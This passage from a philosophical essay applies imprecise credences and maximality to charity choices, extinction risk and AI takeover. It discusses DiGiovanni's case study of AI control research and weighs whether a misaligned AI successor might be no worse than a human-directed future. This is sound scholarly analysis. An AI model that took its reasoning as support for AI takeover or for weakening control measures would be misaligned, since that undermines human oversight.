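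Another difficulty is how to count the functions. If counting them equally means giving each the same probability, it leads back to a single credence, here 0.55. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a measure of how many functions favour an option need not be a probability. Probabilities, they argue, are assigned to rival possibilities of which exactly one is true, and no single function in a representor is the correct one. They are unsure whether this will persuade people, partly because analysts who use the method often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests there is a correct one.

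Even if the reply works, the choice between counting probabilities and odds is as arbitrary here as it was for averages. If we count the odds equally, R is best on 62% of the range instead of 45%, and the domain criterion selects R over S. Robust satisficing also depends on this choice, except when an option is good enough across the whole range.

Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold suits global catastrophic risks, because avoiding catastrophe is the most important thing and a catastrophe is bad whether or not anyone could have prevented it. That is reasonable when everyone agrees on what the catastrophe would be. But in the standard case, survival is worse in expectation than extinction on every function that puts *q* below one half.

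## What did Mogensen argue, and does it apply to extinction risk?

The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish. By GiveWell's 2018 estimate, the Against Malaria Foundation could achieve something as good as preventing the death of a child under five for between $757 and $3,197. Peter Singer thinks a donor who wants to do the most good should therefore choose bednets, since saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen argues that even a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer them. He relies on four premises:

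- Long-run effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.
- The evidence about these effects is incomplete and conflicting.
- Someone with such evidence should have imprecise credences, with a range wide enough that Make-A-Wish does better on at least one probability function.
- Maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out.

If maximality is correct, the other premises imply that giving to either charity is permissible. Mogensen thinks that because maximality might be correct, people should not draw conclusions that conflict with it, such as the usual ranking of the two charities.

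### How Mogensen supports his premises

To show how far the effects of an act can reach, Mogensen retells a story from a priest named Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, told Tremmel that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

The story concerns actual effects, but the argument requires a claim about expected value, which Mogensen supports by appealing to extinction risk. Fewer malaria deaths could affect the environment and the pace of technological change, and both would presumably alter the risk of extinction slightly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that lowering that risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, even on a conservative estimate of the future population. Saving one child's life hardly affects a comparison that includes effects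 of this size.

Mogensen's evidence that the effects are ambiguous comes mainly from research on population. If more children survive, the population may grow, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Many studies find that lower birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find that they do so only in part. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to know which to believe. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. It would put more strain on wildlife and natural resources, but larger populations have historically tended to produce more inventions, and additional happy lives may be valuable in themselves.

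Kollin and colleagues assign numbers to the case. Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The future is worth 50, or −100 if humanity uses up its resources. The probability of depletion is 0.3 if the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 6 on every probability function, while the Against Malaria Foundation's runs from −60 to 15. Bednets lose their advantage if they raise the probability of depletion by more than six percentage points. The example leaves out the possibility that bednets make depletion less likely. Including it would raise the top of the range, but the comparison would still be indeterminate.

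Mogensen argues that credences should be imprecise because an exact probability distribution over all these effects would greatly understate how uncertain they are. This supports having some range, but his argument needs a range wide enough to include a probability function that favours Make-A-Wish, and he admits he cannot prove that it should be so wide. He considers a principle discussed by the philosopher Roger White, that a person's credences should cover every objective chance her evidence leaves open. James Joyce gives a counterexample. Suppose an urn contains many biased coins, and for every coin biased towards heads there is another equally biased towards tails. Someone who picks a coin at random doesn't know its bias, but her credence that it will land heads should still be exactly one half. Joyce does not propose a replacement for the principle. Mogensen adds that people don't always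 know what their own evidence is.

Mogensen says his argument "rests in large part on an appeal to intuition". He considers the intuition strong and common enough that the burden of proof falls on those who deny it.

Mogensen doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He acknowledges that it has faults, such as letting someone turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit, but he finds faults in its rivals too and knows of no rule that is better overall. He is inclined to believe effective altruists' usual conclusions about which causes matter most, but he can't find a decision theory that supports those conclusions, gives serious weight to the long term and reflects how little people know.

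### Criticisms of the argument about charities

In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) replies to Greaves's version of the bednet worry. He distinguishes sensitive causes, which would not have had their effect if circumstances had been slightly different, from insensitive ones, which would have had it in a wide range of circumstances. Pressing a light switch is an insensitive cause of the lamp turning on. A bednet might save a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader, but that effect is sensitive because it also depends on a great many coincidences. Friederich treats sensitive effects like this as cases of simple cluelessness and sets them aside. He thinks people can investigate insensitive effects because these follow a pattern.

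His first example is the fear among some writers that saving lives in poor countries would lead to overpopulation and ecological collapse. Since they made their predictions, life expectancy has risen, extreme poverty and child mortality have fallen, and no catastrophe on the predicted scale has occurred. His second example is GiveWell's search for harmful side effects of bednets, including resistance to insecticide, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities and the loss of skilled workers from other jobs. GiveWell concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

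This is a good answer to worries about the next few decades. It is less effective against Mogensen, who thinks that changing extinction risk by even one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point might decide the comparison. No record of child mortality could rule out an effect that small. Such tiny effects would cancel out only if there were matching reasons on both sides, and the arguments about population don't match.

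Mogensen himself raises another difficulty, which appears when there are more than two options. If bednets do harm by increasing the population, then a family planning programme should do more good than Make-A-Wish. Other possible harms may also have remedies. If at least one remedy does better than Make-A-Wish on each credence function, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, even if the remedy differs from one function to another. Maximality forbids it only if a single remedy does better on every function. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable remedies exist, because many programmes that seemed sensible have had no effect or made things worse.

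Anyone persuaded by *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* will reject the argument at an earlier step and act on a precise best guess. According to Kollin and colleagues, Mogensen has also criticised the imprecise model of cluelessness, in a 2020 paper with Thorstad, because the decision rules that go with it have faults such as permitting too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that intuitions about decision rules shouldn't determine whether a model describes beliefs accurately. That seems right about beliefs, but Mogensen's conclusion is about what a donor may do, so it needs a defensible decision rule as well as an accurate description of her beliefs.

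### What Mogensen says about extinction risk

Mogensen discusses extinction risk only briefly. He imagines people who accept that the long term matters most and therefore turn from bednets to projects such as spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or AI. He objects that we lack good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and have no prospect of getting it. The idea of deliberately shaping civilisation's future arguably became established only with Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet and Godwin, and the results take far too long for anyone to observe. People therefore have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where they can be checked. For these reasons, Mogensen doubts that an impartial person who has imprecise credences and follows maximality would be obliged to pursue such projects, though he says the question needs further study.

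This is weaker than his conclusion about bednets. He doesn't say that work against extinction is wrong or describe any way it might do harm.

Suppose we lack evidence that an act works, so *d*, the amount by which it lowers the risk of extinction, could be anything from zero to three in a million. Suppose also that survival is certain to be good and that the act costs nothing. The act is then better than doing nothing on every probability function except those that put *d* at zero, where the two are equal. Doing nothing would still be permissible only under a version of maximality that, like Mogensen's, requires an alternative to be better on every function before ruling an option out.

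In reality the act costs money that could do good elsewhere. Suppose survival is certain to be worth 10^16 lives, and compare spending $100 on the act with spending it on bednets, which would save about 0.025 lives, ignoring the bednets' long-run effects. The act does more good if the $100 lowers the risk by more than 2.5 × 10^-18. So if the future is very large and sure to be good, weak evidence of success makes the act optional only if some function in the representor gives *d* a value that is negative or extremely close to zero.

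Mogensen's discussion doesn't depend on the future being bad. He worries that donating to one of GiveWell's top charities might make extinction slightly more likely, and he treats this as a possible reason not to prefer that charity. The argument from the sign of the future therefore extends his. It keeps the imprecise credences and maximality, but the ambiguity is about whether survival is good rather than about what a donation causes. It also requires a further intuition, that a reasonable range for *q* extends below the break-even credence.

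### Combining the two doubts

A person can doubt both that an act lowers the risk of extinction and that survival would be good. Suppose, again only for illustration, that *q* runs from 0.4 to 0.7, as before, and *d* from −1 to +3 in a million, so the act might increase the risk. The table gives the long-term gain in millionths of *V*.

| Effect on the risk of extinction | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 |
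|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 in a million (*d* = −1) | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| No change (*d* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls by 3 in a million (*d* = +3) | −0.6 | 0 | +1.2 |

If the representor contains every combination of *q* and *d*, the gain ranges from −0.6 to +1.2. The loss is greatest when the act works well and the future is probably bad. If the act backfires when the future is probably bad, the long-term gain is positive, because the act makes that future less likely.

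As a result, evidence that the act works may not help. If research raised the bottom of the range for *d* from −1 to +1, the gain would still run from −0.6 to +1.2. Learning that *q* is exactly 0.7 would raise the bottom of the gain's range only to −0.4. The gain is positive on every function only if the range for *d* lies entirely above zero and the range for *q* entirely above one half, or if both lie entirely below those values.

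Doubt about *q* doesn't affect the case for protecting people who are alive now, but doubt about *d* does, because an act that might increase extinction risk might also endanger them. With eight billion people alive and *d* ranging from −1 to +3 in a million, the act's expected effect ranges from 8,000 present lives lost to 24,000 saved.

The result also depends heavily on *q* and *d* varying independently. Perhaps they rise together, since a wise and cooperative humanity would be better both at reducing risks and at making good use of its survival. Suppose *d* rises steadily from −1 on the function where *q* is 0.4 to +3 on the one where *q* is 0.7. The gain is then never lower than about −0.004. It is negative only when *q* is between 0.475 and 0.5, where the act slightly lowers the risk but survival is still slightly bad in expectation. The comparison remains indeterminate, but almost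 all of the possible loss disappears.

If *d* instead falls from +3 to −1 as *q* rises, the gain ranges from −0.6 to about +0.1. This relationship might be reasonable if the most effective ways of preventing extinction, such as worldwide surveillance, also made oppressive futures more likely. Someone with no view about how *q* and *d* are related must include many possible relationships in her representor, which leaves her close to the full range.

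### How efforts to reduce risk can backfire

Friederich gives reasons to think that *d* might be negative. He is responding to a 2020 talk in which Greaves suggested that people troubled by complex cluelessness about near-term charities should choose projects for their long-term effects from the start. She recommended reducing the risks of human extinction and of permanently terrible societies. Friederich argues that this doesn't avoid the problem, because people can influence the distant future only by starting a chain of causes and hoping that it leads there. The links in the chain also have other effects, some of which may work against the original aim.

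He describes how this could happen with solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Research could show that the technique is feasible, and governments could then adopt it, keeping temperatures lower than they would otherwise be. But once governments see it as a real option, they may do less to reduce emissions, and the planet could end up warmer overall. The particles would also change rainfall patterns. These side effects don't depend on improbable coincidences, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out like the effects of moving a hand. Small trials might not settle the matter, because even a trial could weaken support for cutting emissions.

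Friederich gives several other examples. A country that reduces its nuclear arsenal may be less able to retaliate, which could tempt an enemy to strike first. Research on enhanced pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could lead to a laboratory leak or help someone make a weapon. A safety-minded company that tries to stay ahead of reckless competitors could make dangerous AI arrive sooner. A public warning about a neglected risk could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

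These examples provide reasons on both sides with no clear way to weigh them, as complex cluelessness requires. They don't show how often such efforts backfire, and Friederich doesn't estimate it. Many of them are objections to one method of reducing a risk rather than to reducing it. Someone who fears laboratory leaks could pay for protective equipment instead of research on pathogens. Friederich allows that there may be measures with no serious drawbacks, but he finds it surprisingly hard to think of any. Searching for asteroids seems a fairly good candidate, since it doesn't make them more likely to hit the Earth.

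Mogensen thinks that if humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, or is about to permanently lock in its values, there are plausibly excellent ways to do good by working on these problems. He denies only that focusing on the long term is a good way to escape complex cluelessness.

### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the argument from imprecision in a 2021 working paper, which later became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). In the 2021 version, they take no position on whether imprecise credences are rational, but argue that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine strong longtermism, using AI as an example.

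They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century at 0.1% or more, which they consider highly conservative because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. On these figures, every $100 lowers the risk by at least 10^-12. That is as valuable as saving 100 lives on their restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, or a trillion lives on their main estimate of 10^24.

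Their test case of 0.001 lives per $100 combines the restricted estimate with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and assumes that $1 billion prevents only 0.001% of such catastrophes. They consider that combination unreasonable as a precise credence, though they admit that this is contentious. They are less confident that every reasonable representor excludes it.

They respond to doubts about *d* more directly when they discuss simple cluelessness. They think it is too pessimistic to claim that attempts to make AI safer are no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their view is plausible, but the objection doesn't depend on the claim they reject. If maximality is correct, the work is optional as long as it does more harm than good on at least one function. And work that is more likely to succeed than to backfire may still not reduce the risk in expectation. For example, a project with a 60%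 chance of lowering the risk by two in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by three in a million has an expected effect of zero.

Greaves and MacAskill's reply has a bigger gap concerning whether the future will be good. Suppose we accept all their figures for AI, assume that the catastrophe would be extinction, and use the restricted estimate. In the standard case, $100 of AI work is worth 100 × (2*q* − 1) lives, which is a loss of 20 lives at *q* = 0.4 and a gain of 40 at *q* = 0.7. It is better than bednets only if *q* is above 0.500125. A representor that contains any lower value of *q* undermines the argument, even if it contains none of the pessimistic figures that they reject. For people who expect the future to be bad, they answer that safety work could also prevent AI from taking control of a surviving civilisation. This defends work on AI, but not reducing extinction risk as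 such.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider whether an aversion to unknown probabilities might count against longtermism. They argue that an altruist with this aversion should care about how ambiguous the state of the world is, not how ambiguous her own contribution to it is. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, makes the world more ambiguous. But doubt about whether the future is good provides a reason. In the standard case, extinction has a value of zero on every function, while the expected value of survival ranges from −0.2*V* to 0.4*V*. If the probability of extinction is the same on every function, lowering it by *d* therefore widens the range of the world's expected value by 0.6*dV*. Greaves and MacAskill think the aversion is irrational, so this point matters only to people who disagree with them about that.

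Kollin and colleagues think that Greaves and MacAskill have "an unjustified amount of confidence". They note that longtermists have tried to overcome ignorance of the far future by focusing on events that would settle its course, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence. They grant for the sake of argument that people can judge the value of such events, and they list extinction as a bad one, but they deny that people can therefore judge the acts meant to cause or prevent them. They cite Friederich's examples of how such acts can backfire, and they think the many causal routes that probably nobody has thought of justify even wider ranges.

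Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable representor contains the functions that would block their conclusion, whereas Mogensen, like Kollin and colleagues, thinks a reasonable representor should contain them. None of them has a general test of which functions are reasonable, but there is sometimes evidence about specific projects. For example, astronomers can check how many large asteroids they have found, and only a strange probability function would imply that finding them makes extinction more likely. When evidence like this makes *d* positive on every function, Friederich's objection no longer applies. The comparison is still indeterminate in the standard case, because the range for *q* includes values on both sides of one half.

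## What changes when the threat of extinction comes from AI?

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successor, so the standard case gives extinction a value of zero. An AI system that destroyed humanity might carry on, copying itself and settling the space that humans would otherwise have used. People who work on AI safety associate this worry mainly with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. The value of preventing such a takeover depends on how a future that humans direct compares with one that the AI directs.

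Let *H* be the expected value of the long-term future if humans stay in charge, and *A* its expected value if an AI destroys humanity and takes over. An act lowers the probability of a takeover from *r* to *r* − *d*. The future is worth (1 − *r*)*H* + *rA* without the act and (1 − *r* + *d*)*H* + (*r* − *d*)*A* with it, so

**long-term gain = *d*(*H* − *A*)**

Preventing an AI takeover is good in expectation whenever *H*, the expected value of humanity's future, is greater than *A*, the value of the AI's future. In the standard case *H* is (2*q* − 1)*V*, which runs from −0.2*V* to 0.4*V* as *q* goes from 0.4 to 0.7, so the break-even credence is (1 + *A*/*V*)/2. For an asteroid, *A* is zero and this reduces to the earlier formula. If the AI's future is worth 0.3*V*, *q* has to be above 0.65. If it is worth −0.3*V*, *q* only has to be above 0.35, so every value from 0.4 to 0.7 is high enough.

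### How the two futures vary together

Nobody knows much about *A*, so suppose it could be anything from −0.3*V* to 0.3*V*. The range of *H* − *A* also depends on how *H* and *A* are related across the representor.

| Relation between *A* and *H* | Range of *A* | Range of *H* − *A* | Preventing a takeover, under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| They vary freely | −0.3*V* to 0.3*V* | −0.5*V* to 0.7*V* | optional |
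| *A* is always 0.1*V* below *H* | −0.3*V* to 0.3*V* | always 0.1*V* | required |
| *A* is always half of *H* | −0.1*V* to 0.2*V* | −0.1*V* to 0.2*V* | optional |
| *A* is always zero | 0 | −0.2*V* to 0.4*V* | optional |

If *H* and *A* vary freely, some probability function pairs the lowest value of a human-directed future with the highest value of an AI-directed one, and *H* − *A* is then −0.2*V* − 0.3*V*, or −0.5*V*. In the second row, *A* has the same range, but *A* is lower than *H* on every function, so preventing a takeover is always better. A person in this position still can't say whether the future will be good. On the functions where *q* is below one half, she expects human survival to be bad and an AI takeover to be worse.

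Preventing a takeover can do harm even when *H* and *A* rise and fall together. In the third row they are perfectly correlated, because the AI's future is half as good as the human one when that is good and half as bad when that is bad. Preventing a takeover therefore does harm whenever *H* is negative. The result in the second row is also fragile, since preventing a takeover would become optional again if *A* were more than 0.1*V* higher on just one function.

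### Would humans do better than a misaligned AI?

One rough way to choose between these pictures is to separate what a civilisation does on purpose from what it does by accident. If digital minds that do useful work tend to be miserable, a human civilisation that ran trillions of them would contain a great deal of suffering, and so would an AI civilisation that needed the same work done. If such minds tend to be content, both civilisations would be better. Suppose these side effects are worth between −0.3*V* and 0.3*V*, and the same amount whoever is in charge. If humans also create 0.1*V* of good on purpose, and the AI creates none, then *H* ranges from −0.2*V* to 0.4*V* and is always 0.1*V* higher than *A*, as in the second row of the table.

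This strengthens Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that agents rarely want suffering. Their argument concerns intentions, so it did not address disasters such as factory farming, which are side effects. But if humans and AI would cause the same side effects, these cancel out of *H* − *A*, leaving only intentions.

But the side effects are unlikely to match exactly. Humans may want meat, servants and entertainment, while an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips may want none of these. The AI might need fewer sentient workers than humans would, or many more. If the side effects could differ by 0.15*V* in either direction, *H* − *A* would range from −0.05*V* to 0.25*V*, so it could again be positive or negative.

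Human intentions could also be worse than an AI's. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to value suffering for its own sake, but people have sometimes wanted their enemies to suffer for its own sake. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) imagines an altruist who finds some human motives "pretty scary" compared with those she expects of future AI systems. The altruist also wonders whether humans or AIs would reflect more before fixing their values for good, and which would be more cooperative.

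*A* also depends on whether the AI would be sentient. If neither it nor anything it builds can feel, *A* is zero, and preventing a takeover is like deflecting an asteroid. If it can feel, and usually gets what it wants, *A* could be well above zero. Someone might fear that the human future will be bad because people will mistreat digital minds. For her, an AI that creates no such minds would be a better successor than humanity, so *H* − *A* is negative on exactly the functions where *H* is negative. We have little evidence about whether an AI would be sentient, since nobody knows which computations produce pleasant or unpleasant experience.

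The full range of −0.5*V* to 0.7*V* is probably too wide, because several of the biggest unknowns, including the welfare of digital minds and how much space anyone can reach, affect both futures in the same direction. But the arguments above don't show that the range lies wholly above zero, which would require the uncertainty that the two futures don't share to be smaller than the advantage of having humans in charge.

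### Other civilisations

If an asteroid wiped out humanity, extraterrestrials or a later species on Earth might take humanity's share of space, so the alternative to *H* is whatever they would do with it. But after an AI takeover, the AI may claim that share itself. Other civilisations would then not get it whether humans or the AI were in charge, so their values would not affect the comparison.

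Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI would expand into space and a 10% chance that it would destroy humanity and go no further. Other civilisations then get a tenth of the weight they have in the asteroid case. Someone with no idea whether extraterrestrials are kind might value their use of the resources at anything from −0.2*V* to 0.4*V*. This uncertainty could widen her range by 0.6*V* for an asteroid, but by only 0.06*V* for the AI. In this one respect, the case for preventing an AI takeover is less uncertain than the case for stopping an asteroid.

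Other civilisations could still affect *H* − *A* if they met ours, since humans and AIs might trade, bargain or fight differently. Such encounters are one of DiGiovanni's reasons for doubting that settlement by humans would be better than by misaligned AI.

### Acts that change what survives

So far the act has changed only the probability of a takeover. Searching for asteroids fits that description fairly well, because it makes a collision less likely and otherwise leaves civilisation much as it was. Most work on AI also affects who ends up in charge and what they want. If an act raises the value of the human-directed future by *x* and that of the AI-directed future by *y*, its long-term gain is

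***d*(*H* − *A*) + (1 − *r* + *d*)*x* + (*r* − *d*)*y***

Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10%, the act lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point, *x* is 0.001*V* and *y* is zero. If *H* and *A* vary freely, the first term runs from −0.0005*V* to 0.0007*V*. The second is about 0.0009*V*, so the total runs from 0.0004*V* to 0.0016*V* and the act is better than doing nothing on every function. A slight improvement to the human future can matter this much because humans will probably stay in charge anyway. By the same reasoning, an act that makes the human future slightly worse can do more harm that way than it does good by lowering the risk of takeover.

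Alignment research aims to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If it works, a takeover becomes less likely, but the makers also gain an obedient and extremely powerful tool, so *x* depends on who they are. If it works only partly, an AI that takes over anyway may have values closer to human ones. This need not make *y* positive, because an AI that cares about minds but misunderstands what is good for them could do more harm than one that ignores them.

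Work to prevent misuse of AI addresses at least two dangers. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen that kills everybody. If no AI could keep itself running afterwards, there would be no successor, and the calculation is the same as for an asteroid. A small group might also use AI to seize power. Humanity would survive, so *d* is zero and the value of preventing the coup depends entirely on *x*.

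Slowing AI development could affect every term. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above some level of capability arrive, in one country or internationally. The group wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would also require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argues in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that about a decade of slower development would allow time to solve alignment, share AI's benefits and keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. Sharing benefits and dispersing power are mostly ways to raise *x*. Someone who thought *H* and *A* were equal, and so saw no long-term gain in preventing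 a takeover as such, could still support the plan for these reasons.

To see how a delay might affect the first term, suppose that superintelligence arrives a year later than it otherwise would, and that this lowers the risk of a takeover by an illustrative one percentage point. If *V* is worth 10^14 lives and *H* and *A* vary freely, the long-term effect ranges from a loss worth 500 billion lives to a gain worth 700 billion. If *A* is always 0.1*V* below *H*, the effect is a gain worth 100 billion lives. If the delay lowered the risk further, the loss and both gains would be larger.

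These figures leave out *x* and *y*. For example, companies could use the extra time to improve their security, which might keep their models away from people who would use them to gain power.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

These calculations require a person to list the futures that matter and estimate roughly what each is worth. DiGiovanni denies that anyone can. His post belongs to a series on unawareness, in which he argues that people haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes of their acts, and have thought of others only in outline. "A misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous variety of futures.

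He extends expected value to cover this problem. The person starts with the hypotheses she has thought of and adds a catch-all for every possibility they leave out. She then imagines more specific versions of each hypothesis. In his example, a misaligned AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. She gives each version a precise value but has no single set of probabilities for them. One probability function might assign 0.8 to the paperclip version and 0.2 to the version where humans keep 1%, while another reverses these figures. If the paperclip version were worth 0 and the other 10, the hypothesis would be worth 2 on the first function and 8 on the second.

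After doing this for every hypothesis, DiGiovanni compares acts with a rule much like maximality, except that the functions also represent ignorance about what each hypothesis contains.

He expects these sets to be so wide that people can't rank their options. One reason is that temperament, interests, reading and friends all influence which possibilities occur to people. Someone eager to act may think more readily of ways acting would help, while a timid person may think more readily of ways it would backfire. The possibilities someone has thought of are therefore likely to be a biased sample, and she doesn't know which way the bias goes.

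DiGiovanni's example is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. This could prevent terrible treatment of AI systems, but it could also help misaligned AI take over by making people sympathize with it. He sees no principled way to decide whether someone who has just thought of that danger should become more pessimistic about the effects she hasn't thought of yet, or by how much. Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't help much either, because every added distinction multiplies the number of categories and each category still contains very different futures.

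He distinguishes doubts about outcomes from doubts about implementation. Here, the first is doubt about whether *H* is greater than *A*, and the second is doubt about whether an act lowers the risk of a takeover without doing something worse elsewhere. Someone needs to answer both before she can say that the act is better than doing nothing.

### The case of AI control

DiGiovanni uses the example of research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing disasters even if they are misaligned. He sorts long-term futures into four kinds: those in which rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans, or relatively malevolent humans fix their values permanently and settle space, and those in which something else happens. To find the value of control research, he multiplies the change it makes to the probability of each kind of future by that future's value and adds the results.

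He sets his scale so that futures under rogue AI are worth between 0 and 1. Futures under benevolent humans are then worth between 0.2 and 2, those under malevolent humans between −0.5 and 0.1, and all others between −0.2 and 1.5. Control research might change the probability of rogue AI by −2 to +1 percentage points, of benevolent humans by −0.5 to +1, and of the other futures by −2.1 to +2.6. The change for malevolent humans is whatever makes the four changes add up to zero.

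The table gives his six calculations in pairs, each meant to isolate one doubt. The changes and values are in the order rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans, other.

| What is in doubt | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value of each future | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the benevolent future | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
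| Effect on the chance of rogue AI | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Effect on the other futures | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The first pair is meant to show what happens when benevolent humans do better or worse than rogue AI, but the result also depends on where rogue AI's lost probability goes. Rogue AI becomes two percentage points less likely, and only one of those points goes to benevolent humans. Nearly all of the other goes to futures that are worth nothing in this pair. The net effect is therefore negative whenever the benevolent future is worth less than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue one. This means control research can do harm in this example even if benevolent humans would do much better than rogue AI.

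To keep the model simple, DiGiovanni also assumes that the values of the four futures vary independently. This is the same as letting *H* and *A* vary freely, and it may make the range of results too wide. For example, perhaps no reasonable probability function assigns a value of 0.7 to the rogue future and only 0.2 to the benevolent one.

But linking the values would not guarantee that control research has a positive value. In the last four calculations, benevolent humans do better than rogue AI by 0.5 or 0.6, yet two results are still negative. In one, the research makes rogue AI more likely, as it might if AI companies became complacent. In the other, it makes rogue AI less likely but mostly increases the chance of some other bad future, perhaps through a war with new weapons. So assuming that *H* is always greater than *A*, as in the second row of the earlier table, removes only the doubt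 about outcomes.

A further problem is that a pause in AI development may displace other people's plans. Suppose the pause by itself is worth 0.1 on every probability function, but it stops another group from running a project worth anything from −0.2 to 0.4. Overall, the pause is then worth anything from −0.3 to 0.3. DiGiovanni gives the general argument, which applies whenever one act displaces another whose value is indeterminate.

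DiGiovanni says that his numbers come "out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones. His calculations show that the ranges leave the sign open, but they can't show that the ranges are reasonable, and how persuasive the case study is depends heavily on that. For example, someone who has studied how companies use control methods and thinks that complacency is a real but minor effect may have a range for the change in the risk of rogue AI that lies wholly below zero. The second negative result in the last four calculations would still trouble her, but the first would not.

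### Replies to the argument

*Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) published responses to the series on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. For the accompanying contest, DiGiovanni (2026) restated his case in three premises in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to think that an idealised version of themselves would give that act a higher expected value. Second, they have no such reason if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their understanding is too coarse for every pair of acts.

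Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the contest drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, and the winning essays did not significantly change their minds. This is some evidence for the arguments the essays challenged, since the judges know the subject well, but all three had also helped to develop those arguments.

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026) accepts imprecise credences but argues that people can still sometimes rank two acts. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. She can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than the sure life on every probability function in her range. But she can also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets. This saves 50 lives in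 expectation however likely the claim is, so it is better than the sure life on every function. Thornley uses a general theorem to show that, under standard conditions, whenever an act isn't best on any function, some lottery over the available acts is better than that act on all of them.

For example, in the earlier choice among four options, M, the modest sure benefit, was worth 0.1 on every function and was never the best option. A lottery with a one-in-ten chance of R (reducing the risk of extinction) and a nine-in-ten chance of S (making bad futures less likely) is worth 0.142 if *q* is 0.4 and 0.121 if *q* is 0.7. It therefore beats M across the whole range, even though neither R nor S does so alone.

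This is a good objection to the claim that people can never rank their options, but it does little to settle the choice between preventing a takeover and doing nothing. If *H* − *A* runs from −0.5*V* to 0.7*V*, each option is best on some functions, so no lottery beats either on every function, and Thornley's rule permits both. Clifton, in his comments as a judge, calls being best on one function a very thin form of support. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He also doubts that anyone must prefer the coin toss, since once the coin has landed they no longer have a reason to prefer the selected bet to the sure life.

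People would also have to know which acts are never best. Thornley proposed comparing an act with slightly different ones. For example, giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation seems never to be best, because no amount of reflection would show that it is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. He concedes in the comments that this test fails, since an act that is never better than slightly different ones might still tie with them for best.

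Magnus Vinding's essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, offers a way to get a verdict from a range that includes zero. Vinding suggests that one act can be better than another to some degree. If an act's gain over doing nothing runs from a negative low to a positive high, a simple measure of that degree is

**(high + low)/(high − low)**

The result lies between −1 and 1. Stopping an asteroid scores 0.2/0.6, or one third, in the standard case, and preventing an AI takeover scores 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, if *H* and *A* vary freely. Both acts are better than doing nothing, though not by much.

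However, these scores depend entirely on the two ends of the range. If the low end for a takeover were −0.7*V* instead of −0.5*V*, the score would be zero, and if the low end were any lower, doing nothing would score higher. In a comment on the essay, DiGiovanni says that once he takes unawareness into account, he sees no reason to think the high end is larger or smaller than the low end. Vinding replies that the evidence for the most plausible strategies is stronger than the evidence against them, and that far fewer comparisons are indeterminate under a graded rule. For AI takeover, though, it is hard to see what evidence would favour −0.5*V* over −0.7*V*.

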